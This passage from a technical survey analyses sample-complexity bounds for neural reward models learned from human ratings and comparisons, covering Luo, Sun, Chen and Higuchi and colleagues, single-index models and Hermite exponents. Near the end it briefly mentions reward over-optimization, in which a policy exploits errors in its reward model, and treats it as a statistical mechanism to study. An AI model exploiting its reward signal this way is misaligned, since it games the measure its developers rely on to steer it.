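up to logarithms. Here d is the number of policy parameters, H the number of steps in a trajectory, and T the number of iterations. The last term, ε_D, is the smallest gap in expected reward that batches of size D can reliably reveal, and it shrinks as H/√D. A small gradient means that the policy is close to a point where small changes no longer help, which need not be the best policy. The factor √d is also large for a language model with billions of parameters. And since each step compares newly generated trajectories, the algorithm cannot learn from an existing preference dataset.

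Zhang and Ying tested it on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, with labels from either a logistic link or a linear one. Three of the baselines assume a logistic link: online DPO, a reward model followed by reinforcement learning, and ZPG, which inverts the link to estimate the size of each reward difference. The fourth, an evolution strategy, keeps whichever policy raters prefer and assumes no link. The final average rewards were:

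| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Reward model | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |
| Evolution strategy | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |

ZPG did slightly better than Sign-SZPO when the link ZPG assumed was correct. When that link was wrong, ZPG lost 388 points on HalfCheetah and 248 on Hopper, while Sign-SZPO lost about 50 on each. Zhang and Ying attribute the baselines' losses to the mismatch, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because the evolution strategy lost 415 points on Hopper without assuming any link. The linear link also changes how often raters err at each reward difference, which can affect any method. The reward model did so poorly under both links that its results are weak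 evidence of how much a wrong link harms a fitted reward.

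## Neural reward functions without assumed structure

If raters dislike responses that are too long or too short, a neural network can represent the reward, but a linear head on a length feature cannot, however many labels it is trained on. The theory for neural rewards assumes only that the preference link is known and that the true reward r* is a smooth function of d inputs.

### Approximation error and sampling error

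A fitted network can be wrong for two reasons. Approximation error occurs when no network in the class closely matches the true reward, and more labels do not reduce it. Sampling error occurs because the labels are a finite, noisy sample, so the network that fits them best is not the one that would fit unlimited data best. A larger network reduces approximation error but increases sampling error.

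Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, make this tradeoff exact. Let l(r) be the expected log-likelihood of a label under reward r, and l̂(r) the average over n labelled pairs. If r̂ is the network in a class F that maximises l̂, then

l(r*) − l(r̂) ≤ 2 × (largest |l(r) − l̂(r)| in F) + (smallest l(r*) − l(r) in F)

The first term is sampling error. It has a factor of 2 because chance can make r̂ look better than it is and the best network in F look worse.

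The approximation error depends on a smoothness parameter β (unrelated to the KL penalty), which is roughly the number of bounded derivatives the reward has. If the network has fixed width and its depth grows with a number M, then, ignoring logarithmic factors, the approximation error is of order M^(−2β/d) and the sampling error is of order M/√n. Choosing M = n^(d/(2d+4β)) makes both errors of order n^(−β/(d+2β)).

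### Why the number of inputs matters

This expression can be derived by dividing the input space into cells and fitting a polynomial in each. Approximating a β-smooth function to within ε requires cells with sides of length ε^(1/β). There are about ε^(−d/β) cells, and each needs about 1/ε² labels to average out the noise. The total is n = ε^(−(d/β + 2)), which rearranges to ε = n^(−β/(d+2β)). With β = 2 and d = 10, halving ε requires 32 times as many cells and 4 times as many labels in each, or 128 times as much data.

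In 1982 the statistician Charles Stone proved that no method can beat this rate in ordinary regression on smooth functions. Luo and colleagues prove a bound with the same expression, but for the squared error. Halving their bound therefore takes 128 times as much data, compared with 4 times for a quantity that shrinks at the parametric rate of 1/√n. Halving the resulting bound on the error itself takes 128², or 16,384, times as much. Their rate is slower than Stone's because they bound the loss of likelihood by the size of the reward error rather than its square, and bound the sampling error over every network in the class, including very poor ones.

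| Case (β = 2, d = 10) | Rate for squared error | Data to halve squared error | Data to halve error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear reward | n^(−1) | 2 times | 4 times |
| Best possible in smooth regression | n^(−2/7) | 11 times | 128 times |
| Luo and colleagues | n^(−1/7) | 128 times | 16,384 times |

These rates are for upper bounds, and a network can do much better when the true reward is simpler than the hardest function in the class. The constants are also too large for the bound to give a useful number. With β = 2 and d = 10, the formula multiplies n^(−1/7) by 81,000, by (log n)² and by a constant that the paper does not specify. Even if we ignore the logarithm and the unspecified constant, it takes more than 10³⁴ comparisons to bring the bound below 1.

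The networks in the theorem are equally unrealistic. For 16,384 comparisons, the theorem prescribes a width of about a million units and a depth of 48,384 layers. Luo and colleagues used that many comparisons in simulations with 10 inputs, but tried widths from 4 to 4,096 and depths from 3 to 13. The policy's performance improved with network size and then got worse, as the tradeoff predicts, though a broad range of sizes did almost equally well.

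The theorem also assumes a fixed set of responses. The reward is smooth in the prompt, but each response has its own unrelated reward function, and raters must compare every response often enough to keep the comparison graph well connected. This suits a system that chooses among a few options, but not a language model, which can write more responses than anyone could compare.

Luo and colleagues assume that the link is known but not that it is logistic, so their result also covers the Thurstone model and models that allow ties. An unknown link need not worsen the exponent. In *Deep Transformation Model*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fit networks by rank correlation, a neural version of Han's estimator. Their data give a numerical outcome for each item instead of a preference label. The loss in their rank objective also shrinks as n^(−β/(d+2β)), up to logarithms. For the smoothed objective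 that they can train in practice, the general guarantee is n^(−β/(2d+2β)), so halving the bound in the example takes 4,096 times as much data.

### From reward error to the value gap

A greedy policy does not need accurate rewards on prompts where one response is clearly best. Luo and colleagues express this with a margin condition. For every alternative to the best response and every t between 0 and 1/2, they assume that

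share of prompts where the best response wins with probability at most 1/2 + t ≤ c t^(α/(1−α))

A larger α means fewer near-ties. For example, if the winning probability is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, a fraction 2t of prompts falls within t of a tie, so α = 1/2 and c = 2. Because the logistic curve has a bounded slope, the condition also limits the fraction of prompts on which the best response is only slightly better than the second best.

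To bound the value gap (which they call regret), they pick a threshold η and divide the prompts into two groups. On prompts where the best response leads by at most η, a mistake usually costs little, and the margin condition makes such prompts rare. On the others, a mistake requires a reward error larger than η. If E² is the mean squared reward error, this happens on a share of prompts of order E²/η². Leaving out constants, the value gap is at most

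η^(1/(1−α)) + E²/η²

and the best choice of η gives a bound of order (E²)^(1/(3−2α)). Without the margin condition the exponent is 1/3, and as α approaches 1 it approaches 1.

This bound can be tightened. The proof assumes that every mistake on a clear prompt costs the maximum possible amount. But a greedy policy prefers the wrong response only if the errors in the two estimated rewards add up to at least the true difference, so the loss cannot exceed those errors. Using this fact replaces E²/η² with E²/η and improves the exponent to 1/(2−α). If E² shrinks as n^(−1/7), halving the bound on the value gap takes:

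| Margin | Exponent in the paper | Data needed | Tighter exponent | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | 1/3 | 2.1 million times | 1/2 | 16,384 times |
| α = 1/2 | 1/2 | 16,384 times | 2/3 | 1,448 times |
| α close to 1 | close to 1 | about 128 times | close to 1 | about 128 times |

Clear preferences help the policy more than they help the reward estimate, because the bound on E² grows exponentially with the range of rewards, as it does for linear rewards.

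Luo and colleagues also tested the effect of ambiguous labels by replacing the choice probabilities of 10% to 80% of the training and validation pairs with random values between 0.4 and 0.6. The value gap grew and varied more between runs as they corrupted more pairs. The experiment doesn't test the exponent, because the true reward and the number of comparisons stayed the same. The true reward in the main simulations was also easier to learn than a general function of ten inputs, since it depended on them only through one weighted sum of their sines.

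### A learned head on a fixed embedding

Sun and colleagues learn a nonlinear head g on a fixed embedding, a case between linear rewards and fully trained networks. Because their network scores each response separately, the rate depends on the embedding's dimension d. It would depend on 2d if the network took both embeddings as a single input.

They assume that g is β-smooth and that near-certain choices are rare, so that the share of pairs in which one response wins with probability at most t is no more than a constant times t^ν, for some ν between 0 and 1. They then bound the KL divergence between true and predicted choice probabilities, with the logarithm capped. For a network with L layers, the bound is of order

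L log²(n) × n^(−(1+ν)β/((1+ν)β+d))

With β = 2 and d = 10, the exponent of n is −1/6 if ν = 0 and −2/7 if ν = 1, so halving that factor takes 64 times as much data in the first case and about 11 times as much in the second. KL divergence behaves like a squared error when the probabilities are close, so the rate for ν = 1 matches the best possible rate in the earlier table. The theorem covers networks whose weights are mostly zero and no larger than 1 in absolute value, conditions that ordinary training does not enforce.

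Accurate preference probabilities imply accurate reward differences only when the responses are close in quality. An error of 0.001 in the probability corresponds to an error of about 0.005 in the reward difference when the true difference is 1, but about 0.15 when it is 5. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend comparing responses with fairly similar rewards.

The dimension is again the main difficulty. The experiments use Gemma-2b embeddings, which have 2,048 dimensions. With β = 2 and ν = 1, halving the bound would take 2⁵¹³ times as much data, so the theorem cannot explain why 40,000 comparisons or fewer were enough to train useful reward models. One possible explanation is that the reward depends on only a few directions in the embedding.

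A flexible head also cannot recover information that the embedding has lost. If a correct proof and one with a sign error have the same embedding, every head gives them the same score. If their embeddings differ in a complicated way, a nonlinear head may separate them even when a linear one can't. Training the backbone could also change the embeddings so that the difference is easy to use, but the theorem does not cover this.

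### Order consistency and classifiers

Sun and colleagues use the term order consistency for their requirement that a reward model rank responses correctly. For any two responses with different true rewards,

(r̂₁ − r̂₂)(r₁ − r₂) > 0

Nobody observes the true order of the responses, so the aim is to agree with the labels instead. An annotator is assumed to pick the better response with a probability that rises from 0.5 towards 1 as the reward difference grows, as in the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models. Since annotators pick the better response more than half the time, a model that agrees with as many labels as possible in unlimited data also has the right order, provided that the model class contains a model with that order.

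They also prove a bound for models that don't agree with every label, but it requires almost noiseless labels. For example, suppose a model agrees with 99% of labels and annotators are right at least 94.3% of the time on every pair. With one choice of constants, the theorem guarantees the right order on only 50% of pairs. Adding the two error rates gives a much better guarantee of about 93%. Neither guarantee helps much with data like InstructGPT's, where the reward model agreed with about 72% of labels.

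If only the order of responses matters, the reward model doesn't need to be trained on pairs. Sun and colleagues propose training a classifier to predict whether a single response was chosen or rejected, and using the log odds of being chosen as the reward. Any standard classifier can be used, including decision trees, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss needs a model that can be trained on differences between scores.

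The classifier estimates how often a response beats a random opponent. If opponents for the same prompt always come from the same distribution, a better response wins more often, so the classifier ranks responses correctly, but it can change the spacing between them. Suppose half the opponents have a reward of −2 and half have a reward of 2. Responses with rewards of 0, 2 and 4 win 50%, 74% and 94% of their comparisons, so their classifier scores are 0, 1.05 and 2.74. The rewards are equally spaced, but the gaps between the scores are 1.05 and 1.69, which would change a KL-penalised policy. The order can also be wrong if the opponents depend on the response, for example if a developer pairs good responses only with other good ones.

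### More than 12,000 simulated runs

Sun and colleagues compared the methods in over 12,000 runs. They combined six language models, two Anthropic datasets (helpfulness and harmlessness), three ways of sampling response pairs, six noise levels, four dataset sizes, three reward models and five random seeds. The language models were Gemma-2b, Gemma-7b, Llama-3-8b and a fine-tuned version of each. The reward models were a Bradley-Terry network, a classifier with the same type of network, and a classifier built from boosted decision trees.

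An existing open-source reward model served as the true reward and generated the labels. The chance of a correct label followed a logistic curve in the reward difference, and changing its steepness produced error rates from 5% to 38%. For each test prompt, the researchers selected the response that the fitted reward model scored highest out of 500 and measured how much this choice improved the true reward.

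The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley-Terry network, except when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. They lost less performance as label errors increased and improved more steadily as the dataset grew from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. The simulated labels came from a logistic link, so a wrong link cannot explain why the Bradley-Terry network fell behind on noisier data. Sun and colleagues used one network configuration throughout, without tuning it for each method, so some of the difference may come from how each model was trained.

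Sun and colleagues also tested comparisons between responses to different prompts. Rewards in these pairs tend to differ more because some prompts get better responses on average than others, and larger differences make correct labels more likely. For example, if rewards within a prompt are normal with a standard deviation of 1 and annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, they pick the better response 67.5% of the time. With a standard deviation of 2, they do so 77.8% of the time. Sun and colleagues prove that cross-prompt pairs get more accurate labels on average, provided that rewards for each prompt follow the same type of symmetric, single-peaked distribution and annotators' accuracy rises with the reward difference at a diminishing rate.

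In the experiments, cross-prompt comparisons gave better reward models than same-prompt ones. They helped most when the two responses to each prompt were the middle two of ten ranked by true reward, a case where same-prompt comparisons often failed to produce a useful reward model. They made little difference when the pair was the best and worst of ten. Randomly chosen pairs had reward differences similar to those of the middle-ranked pairs, which suggests that cross-prompt comparisons could help on ordinary data.

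The simulation favours cross-prompt comparisons, however, because the simulated annotator scores every prompt on one scale. Human raters may have no such scale, or may prefer one topic to another. The theorem also supports comparing responses with similar rewards, which conflicts with the simulation result. Both can hold if same-prompt pairs are so similar that their labels are mostly noise, while pairs with very large differences have predictable labels that carry little information.

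### Bounds on the network's weights

Bounds based on the complexity of a model class can be hard to compute for a neural network. Some also require a coverage coefficient that depends on the unknown true reward and the worst candidate reward in the class. Zhu and colleagues avoided this by extending their linear analysis to the weights of nonlinear models, but part of their error bound stays constant as the amount of data grows.

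Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, remove both the complexity term and the constant. They assume that some weight vector θ* in the model class gives the true reward exactly. In the difference covariance Σ, they replace each feature difference δ with the gradient of the reward difference with respect to the weights, which equals δ when the reward is linear.

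A nonlinear reward adds a term to the curvature of the loss, the average over pairs of the label noise times the second derivative of the reward difference. Zhu and colleagues bound this term by a constant. Chen and colleagues use the fact that the noise has mean zero, so at the true weights the average shrinks as the data grow. If u is the weighted length of the error θ̂ − θ*, their argument leads to

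a₂u² − a₁u + a₀ ≥ 0

where a₀ is of order √(p/n) and p is the number of weights. The inequality holds if u is below the smaller root of the quadratic or above the larger one. Restricting the weights to a small enough ball rules out the second possibility. For large n the smaller root is close to a₀/a₁, so the error goes to zero at the rate √(p/n), as in the linear case. A second theorem evaluates the gradients at the learned weights instead of the unknown true ones. A developer could compute this version, given limits on the size of the reward's derivatives.

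The bound requires the smallest eigenvalue of the new Σ to be positive, which rules out most large reward models. The rank of Σ cannot exceed the number of comparisons, so a model with 6 billion weights and 50,000 comparisons fails the condition. Many networks fail it with any amount of data, because rescaling one layer can be offset in the next without changing the output. The gradient along that direction is zero for every pair, which makes the smallest eigenvalue zero. The permitted ball also shrinks as p grows. So although the bound has no separate complexity term, it depends heavily on the number of weights.

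Chen and colleagues tested a data-collection method based on this eigenvalue, using a network with 84 weights and the simulated HalfCheetah robot. After training on 100 comparisons, the network predicted 73.4% of preferences correctly. Adding 50 randomly chosen samples raised this to 77.4%, while adding 50 chosen to increase the smallest eigenvalue raised it to 96.4%. The gain is large, but they report only one result for each method and no measure of variation between runs.

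### Optimisation and features

All of these theorems assume that training finds a network at or near the global minimum of the loss. Luo and colleagues define their estimate as the exact maximiser of the likelihood and do not study optimisation. Chen and colleagues assume that the loss at the fitted weights is no higher than at the true weights. Sun and colleagues allow a gap of at most a constant times their statistical bound, so training must get closer to the global minimum as the dataset grows. The loss of a multilayer network is not convex, and none of the three papers proves that gradient descent gets close enough.

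The theorems also do not explain how a network finds useful features. The approximation results rest on networks constructed from the true function, much like the cells and polynomials in the earlier calculation. The same construction works for every smooth reward, so the rate is no better when the reward depends on a single direction in the input than when all d inputs matter separately. In training, the true function is unknown, and gradient descent has to find such a direction from the labels.

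## Learning a hidden direction and the reward's shape together

The simplest setting in which a network must find a feature as well as fit a function of it is a reward that depends on a single direction in the input. In a Gaussian single-index model,

r*(x) = σ*(θ*·x), with x ~ N(0, I_d)

The vector x describes a prompt and response by d independent standard normal numbers. The hidden direction θ* has length 1, and the reward link σ* turns the index z = θ*·x into a reward. The learner knows neither θ* nor σ*. (The preference link Ψ plays no part until the labels become comparisons.)

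Suppose z measures tone, from very casual (negative) to very formal (positive). Raters like responses that are clearly casual or clearly formal, but they dislike a mix of the two and dislike extremes even more. The polynomial σ*(u) = −u⁴ + 6u² − 3 has this shape. It equals −3 at u = 0, peaks at 6 when u = ±√3 ≈ ±1.73, and falls to −30 at u = ±3.

### Hermite polynomials and the two exponents

Hermite polynomials split a function of a normal variable into parts of different degrees. The first four are:

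- He₁(z) = z
- He₂(z) = z² − 1
- He₃(z) = z³ − 3z
- He₄(z) = z⁴ − 6z² + 3

For a standard normal z, the average of He_i(z)He_j(z) is zero if i and j differ, and i! if they are equal. The average of f(z)He_i(z), called the i-th Hermite coefficient of f, therefore measures the degree-i part of f.

The information exponent of a reward link is the lowest degree of at least one with a non-zero Hermite coefficient. The example polynomial is −He₄, so its information exponent is 4. The reward is uncorrelated with z because raters like formal and casual responses equally. It is also uncorrelated with z² because the very low rewards further out cancel the high rewards near z = ±1.73.

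Squaring the reward removes that cancellation. The average of σ*(z)²(z² − 1) is 192, so the squared reward has an information exponent of 2. The generative exponent is the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the reward can produce. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) shows that it is at most 2 for every polynomial, and exactly 2 if the polynomial is even, as it is here. No transformation can lower an even link's exponent to 1, because z and −z always have the same reward. Some links that aren't polynomials are harder to learn. For example, z²exp(−z²) has a generative exponent of 4.

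Damian and colleagues also give an equivalent definition, the lowest degree k at which knowing the label changes the expected value of He_k(z). In the example, a response with a reward near 6 must have z² near 3, while the average of z² over all responses is 1. So a learner could find θ* by collecting the highest-rated responses and taking the direction in which they vary most.

### Why a random start carries little signal

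Take a neuron that computes s(w·x), where s is its activation function and w has length 1. Let m = w·θ* be its overlap with the hidden direction. A random w has an overlap of about 1/√d, which is 1/64 for d = 4,096. For unit vectors with overlap m,

average of He_k(w·x)He_k(θ*·x) = k! mᵏ

If the reward link has information exponent k, training near the start pulls w towards θ* with a strength proportional to m^(k−1). With d = 4,096, that factor is 1 for k = 1, 1/64 for k = 2 and 1/262,144 for k = 4.

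We can estimate how many samples this needs with online stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses each labelled response once. With step size η, and ignoring constants, each step raises m by ηm^(k−1). It also adds noise in all d directions, with a squared length of about η²d, so rescaling w to length 1 lowers m by about η²dm. The increase exceeds this decrease only if η is below m^(k−2)/d, which is d^(−k/2) when m = 1/√d. For k of 3 or more, the overlap m takes about d^((k−2)/2)/η steps to become sizeable. Substituting the largest workable η gives d^(k−1) steps.

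*Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) proves this rate up to logarithmic factors. Online SGD needs on the order of d samples for k = 1, d log d for k = 2 and d^(k−1) for larger k. The paper also proves that with many fewer samples, the overlap stays close to zero. Once the overlap is no longer small, the rest of training needs only on the order of d samples, so for k ≥ 2 almost all the data is used for the initial search.

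### Fixed random features

Freezing a random first layer and training only the head avoids the search but increases the number of labels needed. With many neurons, this procedure becomes a kernel method that treats all input directions alike, so it cannot favour polynomials in θ*·x over other polynomials of the same degree. In 4,096 dimensions, there are about 12 trillion independent polynomials of degree 4.

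Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, prove lower bounds for inputs spread uniformly over a sphere. If the number of samples is smaller than d^(ℓ+1) by a factor of even a small power of d, a kernel of this type can fit at most the part of the target with degree ℓ or less. Even with unlimited data, a model with fewer than about d² random neurons does no better than a constant on any target without a linear part.

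In their simulations with 20 to 100 inputs, random features did no better than a constant on a simple quadratic. A related approximation, which also trains the first layer but only to first order around its random start, did no better than a constant on a cubic. A network whose neurons pointed along the directions in the cubic did much better. *How rotational invariance of common kernels prevents generalization in high dimensions* (2021) finds the same barrier for a wide range of kernels and input distributions, even when the labels have no noise.

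For Gaussian inputs, Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024), in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, give the kernel requirement as order d^q for a polynomial of degree q. For the example, leaving out constants and logarithms, the requirements are:

| Method | Order | With d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen random features | d⁴ | 280 trillion |
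| Online SGD on raw ratings | d³ | 69 billion |
| Best efficient method that only correlates inputs with raw ratings | d² | 17 million |
| Best efficient method that can transform the ratings | d | 4,096 |

These are growth rates, not estimates for a real project. The ordering also holds for sums of functions of several hidden directions. *Learning sum of diverse features* (2024) finds that the resources kernels need depend on the polynomial's degree, while those gradient training needs depend on its information exponent.

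The kernel bounds apply only to random features, and the features of a frozen pretrained backbone are far from random. If one of them already measures tone, the head only has to learn a function of one variable.

### Transforming the ratings

In the gradient of the squared loss, a rating y appears only multiplied by some function of x. Methods that use y only in this way need on the order of d^(k/2) samples, where k is the information exponent. Methods that can first transform y need on the order of d^(p/2), where p is the generative exponent, or d if p is below 2. Damian and colleagues prove lower bounds of this form for two broad classes of efficient algorithms and give an algorithm that matches them. With unlimited computing time, a brute-force search needs only on the order of d samples for any link.

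Lee and colleagues show that gradient descent can transform the ratings without any change to the loss. It only has to use the same example twice in a row. If w starts at zero, the first step moves it to ηs′(0)yx. In the second step, the neuron's input w·x is then ηs′(0)‖x‖²y, so the new gradient contains

y s′(ηs′(0)‖x‖²y) x

which is a non-linear function of y. Expanding s′ in powers of y gives terms in y², y³ and so on, and one of these has the lower exponent. They prove that a two-layer network trained this way learns any polynomial link from order d samples, up to logarithms.

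They also trained a network with 1,024 neurons on He₃, which has an information exponent of 3. With reused data, it reached a low error from roughly d samples, while online SGD achieved no noticeable overlap even with roughly d² samples. The theorem is limited in practice because its constant grows exponentially with the degree of the polynomial, and its proof relies on specially randomised activation functions and layer-by-layer training.

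For links with a generative exponent p above 2, their guarantee needs order d^(p−1) samples, more than the lower bound of d^(p/2). *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) studies whether two-layer networks can close this gap.

### Training the first layer on weighted ratings

Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, apply these ideas to reward models and follow the error through to the final policy. They assume that a rater gives each response a numerical score, y = r*(x) + ζ, where the noise ζ is uniform between −τ and τ. The reward link is any non-constant polynomial with an upper bound. The reward model is a two-layer network with N neurons:

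r(x) = (1/N) × sum over j of a_j s(w_j·x + b_j)

The first layer, made up of the directions w_j and biases b_j, is the feature map φ. The weights a_j form the head.

They train the directions first, with the head fixed at small random values, the biases at zero, and the weighted loss exp(y/β₁)(y − r(x))². The feature-learning temperature β₁ controls how strongly the loss favours highly rated responses. Because the network's output is small at this stage, the main part of the gradient is proportional to y exp(y/β₁)s′(w·x)x. The weighting has therefore replaced the rating y with

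y exp(y/β₁) = y + y²/β₁ + y³/(2β₁²) + …

Let p be the generative exponent of σ*, and let I be the smallest power for which (σ*)^I has information exponent p. The coefficient of y^I in the series is proportional to β₁^(−(I−1)), so the degree-p signal scales the same way for large β₁. In the example, p = I = 2 and the leading signal is 192/β₁.

Higuchi and colleagues prove that, if β₁ is above a constant that does not depend on d, a constant fraction of the neurons find θ* in two steps. Up to logarithms, the numbers of samples are:

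- **Weak recovery.** The overlap rises from about 1/√d to at least 1 over a power of log d. This takes β₁^(2(I−1)) d^(p−1) samples, with d in place of d^(p−1) if p is 1.
- **Strong recovery.** The overlap reaches 1 − ε after a further β₁^(2(I−1)) d/ε² samples.

In the example, weak recovery takes order β₁²d samples, whereas online SGD without the weighting would need order d³. An earlier analysis by Nishikawa and colleagues, which clipped the exponential, required β₁ to grow with a power of log d. A temperature that high would make the weights nearly equal and weaken the signal they are meant to create.

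The factor β₁² is accurate only at high temperatures. For the example without rating noise, numerical integration gives the exact signal. The last column below divides the squared signal by the mean square of y exp(y/β₁), a rough measure of the noise in the gradient. The number of samples needed is roughly inversely proportional to this ratio.

| β₁ | Degree-2 signal | Leading term, 192/β₁ | Signal-to-noise ratio |
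|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 19 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 10 | 64 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 390 | 192 | 0.40 |

Lowering β₁ from 100 to 10 would cut the number of samples about sixfold, not the hundredfold expected from the factor β₁². Below 10, the ratio gets worse because a few very highly rated responses dominate the gradient. This fits Higuchi and colleagues' explanation that β₁ has a lower limit because a low temperature too early makes the network overfit to a few misleading samples.

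The recovery theorem covers only the leading part of the gradient, not full training of both layers. It also requires the activation to have a non-zero Hermite coefficient of degree p. For example, a neuron with no quadratic part cannot detect a quadratic signal. For strong recovery, Lee and colleagues also assume that the higher coefficients of the reward link and the activation agree in sign, which keeps the pull towards θ* from reversing partway. Higuchi and colleagues do not list this condition in their theorem.

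### Fitting the head on frozen features

Once the directions are close to θ*, Higuchi and colleagues draw random biases b_j and freeze the first layer. They then approximate the curve σ* by a weighted sum of shifted copies of the activation. Only the weights a_j are still trained, so fitting them is a convex problem, as it is for any linear head.

Ridge regression fits the head to T₂ new rated responses by minimising a weighted squared error plus a penalty on the squared size of the head's coefficients. The error weighting matters because the final policy reweights responses by exp(r/β₂), where β₂ is the strength of the KL penalty. When β₂ is low, the policy concentrates on responses with high estimated rewards, so errors on those responses harm its performance most.

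The first scheme weights each response by its own rating, exp(y/β₂). A response whose rating is too high by chance gets extra weight, so the fit is biased upwards. With noise between −1 and 1 and β₂ = 0.5, the bias is 0.54. The bias cancels in the policy because it is the same for every response, but this requires the noise to have the same distribution everywhere. If raters disagreed more about jokes than about arithmetic, the fit would overrate jokes relative to arithmetic.

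The second scheme weights each response by exp(r₀(x)/β₂), where r₀ is a frozen preliminary reward called the surrogate. This avoids the bias because the weights do not depend on the rating noise, and it is closer to how a developer might reweight data with an existing reward model. In the version they analyse, r₀ combines the recovered directions with the original random head, so its peaks may not be where the true reward is high. They suggest updating the surrogate several times during training, and say that the same argument applies to each round.

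### From the fitted reward to the value gap

Higuchi and colleagues compare the learned policy with the policy that the true reward would give at a target temperature β*. They split the gap in value between the two policies into three parts.

The first part comes from using a temperature β₂ that differs from β*. In the example, the reward near each peak is about 6 − 12t², where t is the distance from the peak. At low temperatures, the average reward of the ideal policy is then about 6 − β₂/2. Deploying at β₂ = 0.5 when the target is β* = 0.1 therefore lowers the average reward by about 0.2. If the peak were flatter, with t⁴ in place of t², the reduction would be half as large.

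The second part comes from restricting the policy to a ball in the space S, which is spanned by θ* and the neurons' directions. Without this restriction, the policy might not be well defined, because the fitted reward is a polynomial that can rise without limit far from the data, and the factor exp(r/β₂) could then outweigh the Gaussian tails. For a fixed radius, this part is at most a constant times β₂.

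The third part is the cost of errors in the fitted reward r̂. To bound it, consider the rewards r* + t(r̂ − r*) as t goes from 0 to 1. The average true reward of the corresponding policy changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the true reward and the error r̂ − r*, divided by β₂. Adding a constant to the error does not change the covariance. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

learning cost ≤ (2MD/β₂) × (root-mean-square error of r̂, after removing the best constant)

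where M is the largest absolute true reward in the ball. The error is an average over the reweighted training distribution, and D measures how well that distribution covers the policies along the path. D plays the same role as the coverage term for linear rewards.

For the example polynomial, leaving out D and all constants, the bounds on the learning cost have these terms:

| Weights | Approximation term | Sampling term |
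|---|---|---|
| From ratings | β₂^(−7/4) (1/N + ε) | β₂^(−11/8) T₂^(−1/4) |
| From a surrogate | β₂^(−1−D_S/2) (1/N + ε) | β₂^(−1−D_S/4) T₂^(−1/4) |

Here D_S is the dimension of S, which can be as large as N + 1. More neurons and better-aligned directions reduce the approximation term, and more ratings reduce the sampling term. At a fixed temperature, halving the sampling term takes 16 times as many ratings. Halving β₂ without increasing the sampling term takes about 45 times as many ratings with rating weights, and 16,384 times as many with surrogate weights and D_S = 10.

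The surrogate bound is so much worse because it allows for a surrogate whose narrow peak lies among responses the reference policy rarely produces. A broader peak gives a smaller exponent than D_S. When the peak is narrow, most of the weight falls on a few samples. Higuchi and colleagues see this as one statistical mechanism behind reward over-optimization, in which a policy exploits errors in its reward model.

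The coverage factor D depends on the fitted reward and may grow as β₂ falls, so the table does not show the full effect of a low temperature. Higuchi and colleagues suggest replacing D with an upper limit chosen in advance, then choosing, among the temperatures that keep the learning bound below some tolerance, the one with the smallest combined loss from temperature and truncation. If β* would make the learning bound too large, the developer deploys at a higher temperature.

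The temperature β₁ matters only while the first layer is learning θ*. The second temperature, β₂, can therefore be lower than β₁ if there are enough ratings to fit the head accurately where the policy concentrates.

### Comparisons instead of ratings

Higuchi and colleagues assume numerical ratings, so their theorems do not apply directly to comparisons. The main difficulty is that transforming a two-valued label does not help. If the label Y is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, every function of Y has the form a + bY. For example, Y² is always 1, and weighting by exp(Y/β₁) gives all wins one constant weight and all losses another. The information and generative exponents of such a label are therefore equal, and they can be high. Damian and colleagues cite a two-valued label for which both are 4.

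But a comparison already transforms the reward. Suppose the two responses have independent Gaussian vectors x and x′, with indices z and z′. Averaging over the opponent, the probability that the first response wins is

W(σ*(z)), where W(r) = average over z′ of Ψ(r − σ*(z′))

The function W is increasing but generally not linear, so W(σ*(z)) can have a lower information exponent than σ*(z). For the example polynomial and the logistic link, numerical integration gives:

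| Index z | Reward | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 18% |
| ±1 | 2 | 70% |
| ±1.73 | 6 | 93% |
| ±3 | −30 | 0.3% |

A win probability cannot fall below zero, so the very low rewards at extreme values of z no longer cancel the high ones. W(σ*(z)) has a degree-2 coefficient of about 0.18 and an information exponent of 2. The average z² is about 1.35 for winning responses and about 0.65 for losing ones.

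This signal is enough to find the hidden direction. In every direction at right angles to θ*, winners and losers have the same variance, so

average of Y(xxᵀ − x′x′ᵀ) ≈ 0.71 θ*θ*ᵀ

The leading eigenvector of this matrix is θ*, up to sign. With n comparisons, the sampling error is of order √(d/n) by standard results on random matrices, so estimating θ* takes on the order of d comparisons.

Ordinary reward-model training may use the same signal. When all scores are near zero, the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss for a pair is −(Y/2)(∇r(x) − ∇r(x′)), which correlates the label with each response separately. On average, each neuron's gradient therefore depends on W(σ*(z)) rather than the raw reward. Online SGD might then find the direction from order d log d comparisons instead of d³, by analogy with Ben Arous and colleagues' result for an exponent of 2. This calculation covers only the start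 of training for one polynomial and doesn't prove that training succeeds.

The signal depends on the curvature of the preference link Ψ. If Ψ were linear, W would be linear too, and the information exponent would stay at 4. The logistic curve is nearly linear for small reward differences, so noisier raters weaken the signal. Dividing all the rewards in the example by 10 reduces the coefficient from 0.18 to about 0.03, which would require roughly 30 times as many comparisons. Pairs with similar rewards also weaken the signal, and two responses to one prompt are more likely to be similar than the independent responses assumed here. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) shows that high noise can make efficient learning much harder even when the exponents look favourable.

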